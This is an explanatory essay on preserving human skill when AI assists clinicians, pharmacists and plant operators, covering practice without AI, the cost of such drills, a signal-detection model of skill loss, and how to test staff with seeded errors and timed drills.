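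The existing model for such drills comes from surgery, where eye surgeons sometimes rehearse what to do when vitreous, the gel inside the eye, escapes during an operation. According to Ong and colleagues, hospitals usually organise these drills as needed rather than on a regular schedule. Much of medicine has no equivalent of an operating theatre in which to rehearse. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) notes that the proposals include developing simulators for non-surgical work from beginning to end, such as taking a patient's history, choosing tests and making a diagnosis.

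Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' use of AI in clinical care until they have basic competence, then continuing to check that their skills develop. The experiments with programmers and Turkish school students give this caution some support. But the three Polish doctors who trained with AI later worked well without it, so a complete ban may be unnecessary. A hospital could instead give trainees a version of the AI that shows its answer only after they have recorded their own, similar to the more successful maths assistant in Turkey.

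### Withholding AI from real patients

Pilots can practise flying by hand in good weather with very little extra risk to their passengers. But a doctor who practises by turning off a useful AI system may miss a growth that it would have marked, and the patient gains nothing from the doctor's practice.

A quota for unaided practice could lead doctors to miss adenomas in some patients. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, and AI raises the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma from 28.4% to 36.5%. If the clinic sets aside 10% of its patients for unaided practice, doctors would find adenomas in roughly eight fewer patients a year than if they used AI for everyone.

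If the practice works, the doctors' unaided detection rate stays at 28.4% instead of dropping to 22.4%. But if the AI is out of service for 2% of patients, the preserved skill benefits only 20 people a year. Doctors find adenomas in about one more of them, after missing adenomas in eight patients because of the quota. The AI would have to be out of service about 12% of the time for the preserved skill to make up for those misses.

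Preparing for outages therefore seems a poor reason to withhold AI that helps this much. A better reason would be that practising without AI also makes doctors more alert when it is on, so that they find growths it doesn't mark. In this example, an improvement of about 0.8 percentage points on AI days would make up the difference. The colonoscopy studies are too small and contradictory to show whether practice has that effect.

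The case for practising without AI also depends on how much the AI helps. The six experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps no more often with AI than without it, so turning it off for some of their patients would probably have done little harm. Turning it off would be harder to justify in the Nairobi clinics, where AI warnings reduced diagnostic errors.

Hospitals already accept some risk to current patients so that future ones will have good doctors. Trainees operate on real people, often more slowly than their teachers would, but a senior surgeon stands beside them and can take over. A patient whose experienced doctor has turned off the AI has no such backup, and may not know that the hospital could have provided one. At the least, a hospital that withholds AI for practice should tell patients and let them decline.

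A radiologist who records her own reading of a scan before seeing the AI's result practises unaided, and the patient still benefits from the AI. If a second look after seeing the AI's result takes 15 seconds, doing this for 500 scans a year adds about two hours. The method is less suitable for an urgent head scan if waiting for her unaided reading delays a warning of bleeding.

Colonoscopy is harder because the doctor has to search during the procedure. A nurse could watch the AI's markers on a separate screen and speak up if the doctor moved past one. That would protect the patient, but the doctor might be less careful knowing that the nurse was watching.

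Practising on archived cases poses no risk to patients. A hospital can choose scans with confirmed diagnoses, include rare cancers and cases that the AI got wrong, and give radiologists feedback the same day. The task is close to a radiologist's real work, but a recorded colonoscopy trains a doctor to recognise growths, not to steer the camera or expose the folds of the bowel. People may also try harder on archived cases because they know it is an exercise, so good scores don't guarantee the same care at the end of a long day.

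It would be unusual for a hospital to need real patients for every part of the practice.

### A year's programme for one control room

Chemical plant operators can practise on a real distillation column, with no patients at risk, as long as the interlocks and shutdown system stay on. If ten operators take turns supervising an AI controller on the column, the plant could give each of them 32 hours of practice and testing a year.

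| Activity | How often | Hours a year | What the plant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the real column by hand | 1 hour a month | 12 | How steadily the operator holds the level and temperature |
| Diagnose a past fault from plant records | 30 minutes a month | 6 | The explanation, and the readings that led to it |
| Simulator session in pairs | 2 hours a quarter | 8 | Time to notice, understand and act |
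| Unannounced period without the AI | 2 hours, twice a year | 4 | Time until the column is stable |
| Operating test, alone and without AI | 2 hours a year | 2 | Pass or fail on each task |

The monthly hour of practice maintains the operator's feel for how slowly the column responds. She does it in calm conditions with a colleague beside her, and returns to conventional control if the level drifts too far. When she works through the fault records, she sees the readings only up to the moment someone first noticed the problem, and has to say what is wrong before she learns the answer. This exercises the diagnostic skill that seems to fade fastest.

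Each simulator session contains three scenarios in an order that only the instructor knows. One is the drifting temperature sensor, and another is the cooling-pump failure that the AI masks. The third might be a valve movement that looks odd but is correct, so the operator should leave the AI on. Without scenarios like the third, operators would learn to switch the AI off whenever anything looked strange.

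The plant may already have a simulator if its engineers built one to train the AI, as engineers did at Yokkaichi. They should check it against records of real upsets before operators use it. If the simulator is wrong about how the column behaves in a cold snap, the operators will learn the same mistake as the AI.

For the unannounced periods, the shift supervisor switches off the AI when the neighbouring units are steady, and ends the exercise if anything else goes wrong. Someone from outside the operator's own shift runs the yearly test, so that nobody has to fail a close colleague.

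New operators spend their first three months running the column by hand and on conventional control before they supervise the AI. Anyone who has been away for three months works two 12-hour shifts with a colleague, including a tour of the unit and a full handover, before taking charge again. These periods, like the frequencies in the table, are judgements. The nuclear rules provide a model for the yearly test and the supervised return, but research on skill loss gives no formula for the rest.

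Half of each operator's 32 hours take place during normal shifts. The other 16 require someone to cover for the operator, which comes to 160 hours for the whole team and costs $9,600 at $60 an hour. An instructor needs 40 hours for the simulator sessions and 20 for the tests, which adds $3,600 at the same rate.

Running the column without the AI also uses more steam. If the AI saves 40%, as at Yokkaichi, manual control needs about two-thirds more steam than the AI does. If steam costs $50 an hour with the AI on, 160 hours without it add about $5,300. This brings the cost of the programme to about $18,500 a year, excluding the simulator itself.

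Avoiding unnecessary shutdowns is a stronger financial reason for the practice than preventing accidents. If a shutdown costs $500,000, the programme pays for itself by preventing one every 27 years. With the accident figures used earlier, preventing accidents would not justify the expense. The independent shutdown system already prevents most of them, and one $10 million accident every 10,000 years costs an average of only $1,000 a year. A plant with weaker automatic protection, or one where an accident could kill people, would have more reason to pay for the practice.

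An operator who fails the yearly test should work alongside a colleague, practise the tasks she failed and take the test again. The nuclear rules similarly require an accelerated programme for operators whose evaluations show they need one. If most of the team fail the same scenario, the plant should go beyond retraining and either improve the display or limit what the AI may do until the team can handle its failure.

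## Measuring how much unaided skill is enough

The hours of practice in that control-room programme were set by judgement. An organisation could instead decide what share of errors its staff must catch while the AI system is off, and then test whether they have the skill to do it. Gan and Gan designed their model to connect those two steps.

The model describes people and an automated checker looking for the same kind of error. For example, an AI system and pharmacists in a hospital might both check every prescription for dangerous doses. When the AI is out of service, the pharmacists check alone.

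### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

The model measures detection with d′, the index that combines hits and false alarms. When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add up, so the pharmacists and the AI each contribute some units to a total. People with no special training contribute 0.25 units. If the pharmacists wrongly query 5% of correct prescriptions, then

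share of errors caught = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + AI) − 1.645).

Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The threshold of 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%.

Suppose the pharmacists have 2 units of skill, and the hospital could pay for enough practice to give them a third. The benefit depends on how good the AI is:

| | Errors caught with 2 units of skill | With 3 units | Gain in points |
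|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI working (2.25 units) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Strong AI working (16 units) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |
| AI out of service | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 |

If the AI is out of service 20% of the time, the third unit of practice results in about 8 more errors caught in every 100 with the weak AI, but only 2 or 3 more with the strong one. The practice costs the same in both cases, so a hospital with the strong AI has less reason to pay for it, even if its managers know exactly what will happen when the AI fails.

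Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that make this choice repeatedly, each with a different checker. The results below are for the period after a long stretch of normal operation.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Units of skill | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
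| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation, not from workplaces. The organisation with the best checker still does a little training, but its staff catch not many more errors than untrained people, who would catch about 13%. It recovers most of what it lost within ten periods because it starts rebuilding skill immediately. The model doesn't define the length of a period, so ten periods could be ten weeks or several years.

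Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. A hospital that looked only at its yearly total would not see how many errors it misses during failures.

The model is not a reason to refuse better AI, since the organisation could pay for both the checker and staff's unaided skill. Requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors unaided would add about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

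### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends most on the assumption that human skill also catches errors while the checker is working, which makes a better checker a substitute for skill. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a different situation, in which keeping a worker involved reduces output now but builds the skill needed when AI fails. Gan and Gan point out that if people mattered only during failures, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Manual control of a distillation column is closer to that case, because the operator uses it only when the AI is off.

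Some tools also make experts more useful. An AI system might flag an unusual combination of drugs that only an experienced pharmacist can assess. If the organisation limits false alarms to below about 2.3%, extra skill can become more valuable as a weak checker improves.

The other assumptions affect the size of the result. Skill fades by 15% a period, and the checker is out of service 20% of the time, usually for several periods in a row. A working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so preparing for a failure seldom looks urgent. Each organisation also bears the full cost of the errors it misses. If the organisation with the middle checker bore only 30% of that cost, it would keep 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and would catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first failed.

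### Setting a target and a reserve

Suppose the hospital wants its pharmacists to catch 90% of dangerous doses without the AI, while querying no more than 5% of correct prescriptions. They need

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93.

Squaring this gives 8.56. Subtracting the 0.25 units of skill that untrained people have leaves 8.31, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the middle checker keeps. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 70% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, had a total of 4.7.

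People need more than the target level of skill on the day the AI fails, because their skill may keep fading until new training takes effect. In a separate example, Gan and Gan set the required skill at 1 and assume that people lose 10% of their skill each period. The AI fails in period 0, and training that starts then first helps in period 4, so people have to rely on their existing skill for the four decisions before that.

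| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Starting at 1.372 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Skill fades three times between the first decision and the last, so the starting level has to be 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

At that rate of loss, pharmacists who could initially catch exactly 90% of dangerous doses when the AI failed would catch about 81% by period 3. To keep catching at least 90%, they would need to start with 8.31 × 1.372 ≈ 11.4 units of skill, enough to catch about 96%. If training took ten periods to take effect instead of four, they would need to start with nearly 2.6 times the target skill.

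The reserve can be smaller if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if trainees are about to qualify. In the example, trainees who added 0.1 units each period would exactly replace the loss, so a starting level of 1 would be enough.

The length of each failure matters as well as the total downtime. An AI system that is down for half an hour a day and one that is down for a week each year are both out of service about 2% of the time. The pharmacy could let most prescriptions wait half an hour, but during a week-long failure it would depend on its pharmacists' unaided skill.

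*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for keeping services running when AI fails, calls a fallback "fictional" if the organisation has let the manual process deteriorate. It counts people as a safeguard only if they are available, still competent and get regular practice. The reserve calculation can quantify "competent", but only if the organisation can measure its staff's skill and how fast that skill fades.

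### Testing a team

A test should concentrate on one kind of error, because a pharmacist who spots tenfold overdoses may still miss two drugs that interact dangerously. It should also use the cases people would face when the AI fails. If the AI is likely to fail because the hospital has started treating newborns, the test should include prescriptions for them.

Real errors are often too rare to provide enough cases. *Look how far we have come*, a review of training for people who read mammograms, reports about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in rich countries. Audits of ordinary work can therefore take several years to establish how good a reader is. A faster method is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among verified cases. The pharmacy could take old prescriptions that two specialists have confirmed as correct and change the dose in some of them.

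Airports test security officers during live screening every day. Their scanners insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags. When an officer reports a threat, the scanner immediately shows whether it was one of these images. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers' scores predicted how well they did when people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. A pharmacy that inserted false prescriptions with deliberate errors into live work would need an equally dependable way to stop them from reaching patients.

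The airport's system recorded only hits and misses, so an officer could score well through skill or merely by being suspicious. Seeded errors can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People may learn to spot these signs of a test instead of the threats themselves. A pharmacy would make this less likely by copying the doses in its seeded errors from real past mistakes.

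Britain's breast screening programme tests its mammogram readers separately from their daily work. According to Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, every reader must take part in a scheme that provides 60 cases twice a year, with more difficult cancers than usual. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared 447 readers' test scores with three years of their real work. Readers who did well at work at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women scored higher on the test than those who did poorly at both. The comparison is good evidence that a test set can reflect ability at work, but not that it can detect a slow decline.

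The pharmacists should take the test both with and without the AI. Half of them could check one set of prescriptions with the AI and another set without it, while the other half do the reverse, so that nobody sees the same prescription twice. The test should also include plenty of correct prescriptions, so that the hospital can count false alarms.

Suppose the pharmacists catch 50% of errors without the AI and 91.1% with it, with a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases. Their squared d′ is 2.71 without the AI and 8.96 with it, so the AI adds 6.25 units. The hospital should then score the AI alone on the same cases. If its squared d′ is also 6.25, the pharmacists are using all the information it provides. If they had caught only 80% of errors with its help, the AI would be adding about 3.5 units, and the hospital would need to find out why. The pharmacists might be deferring to the AI when it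 is wrong, or they and the AI might miss the same errors. Part of the gap could also come from the AI only passing or failing each prescription, which gives the pharmacists less information than a graded score.

Repeating the AI's test on recent prescriptions can reveal a silent failure, because the AI's score will drop if the work has changed in ways it cannot handle. Repeating the pharmacists' test shows how long their skill lasts. If their skill fell from 8.31 units to 6.06 after three months without practice, they kept 73% of it, a loss of 10% a month. The hospital needs to record how much unaided checking each person did so that it can tell lasting skill from skill renewed by practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task to prevent fatigue and over-reliance, and a rota of that kind would provide these records.

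### How many cases a test needs

Gan and Gan calculate that, in a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for a team that catches half of the errors. The standard error is how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. For squared d′ it is about 0.8, so the test can easily distinguish this team's squared d′ of 2.71 from the 8.56 it would need to catch 90% of errors.

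The same test would not detect one period of skill loss. A team with 2.46 units loses 0.37, which lowers its detection rate from 50% to about 45%. On 100 errors, it would catch about 5 fewer, but chance alone commonly shifts the count by 5 in either direction.

Chance affects the false alarms even more. A team with a true rate of 5% might easily challenge 3 of 100 correct cases in one test and 7 in the next. That difference would change its measured d′ by 0.4, more than three times the real decline. Using 400 correct cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16.

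To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss after one period, the hospital would need about 7,000 errors and 7,000 correct cases in each of two tests. If it waited five periods without the team practicing, about 400 of each would be enough, because the loss would be nearly four times as large. It could also pool results from many pharmacists, although an average can hide one person's steep decline.

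Very small tests can barely show that someone has any skill. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) gives an example in which an observer detects 10 of 14 signals and raises 4 false alarms in 14 trials without a signal. The estimated d′ is 1.13, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to more than 2.

Judging individuals also takes more cases than sorting people into rough groups. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeded images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. This means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. By the formula they used, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 170 images per officer,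 and 0.9 would require about 390.

Even a large test cannot show why skill fell. Gan and Gan propose a trial that introduces an AI checker to teams in random order and tests their unaided skill throughout. Teams still waiting for the checker would show how skill changes without it over the same months. Giving extra training to some teams, chosen at random, would show whether training makes up for the lost practice.

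### Managing with less skill

A hospital whose pharmacists fall short of the target can train them, but it may have cheaper options.

An organisation can accept more false alarms while the AI is down. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the best checker, and from 50.0% to 78.9% for the one with the middle checker. It also reduces the skill needed to catch 90% of errors from 8.31 units to 4.26. But pharmacists would then query 200 of every 1,000 correct prescriptions instead of 50, which adds 12.5 hours of work at five minutes a query.

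A second automatic checker can replace some of the missing evidence. A simple program with a d′ of 2 that compares each dose with a fixed maximum would contribute 4 units and reduce the skill needed from 8.31 to 4.31. Accepting the extra false alarms gives almost the same reduction. But the program must keep running when the AI stops, and it must not share the AI's mistakes. If both take their maximum doses from the same faulty drug database, both will approve the same overdose.

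The pharmacy can also delay decisions or suspend part of its service. A routine repeat prescription can wait until the AI is working again, but an antibiotic for someone with a life-threatening infection cannot. An organisation needs enough unaided skill to do the work that cannot safely wait, and may need almost none if all of its work can.

### Drills for what the model leaves out

The model covers whether people can recognise an error, but not how quickly they respond, how well they work together or whether they can physically carry out the remedy. On an untimed test, the pharmacist still scores a hit for recognising an overdose an hour after the nurse has given it.

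Nuclear plants have a method for testing whether operators can complete manual work in time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers equipment that operators must work by hand, outside the main control room, to shut a reactor down safely after a fire. The plant estimates the time between the warning sign and serious harm. It then runs timed drills to measure how long operators take to diagnose the problem, fetch tools, reach the equipment, operate it and check that the action worked. It has to allow extra time for conditions a drill may not reproduce, such as smoke, a locked door or a stiff handwheel.

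Under the guidance, an action is feasible if a crew can complete it in time at all, even once in three attempts. It is reliable only if different crews can dependably repeat it under varying conditions. A plant that counts on its operator to fail no more than one time in ten would need about 30 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident of that. The control room described earlier could run 40 simulated faults a year by giving each of its five pairs of operators two faults in every quarterly session. The results will still slightly overstate how well operators would perform on the job, because operators in a simulator expect a fault.

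Operators already practise physical control when they run the column by hand for an hour each month, and the plant tests it by recording how steadily each of them holds the level. To test teamwork, the simulator instructor can change the pairs and record when each person notices the fault, when they tell their colleague and who acts. Both operators may recognise the fault within a minute and still fail the drill because each thinks the other has closed the valve.
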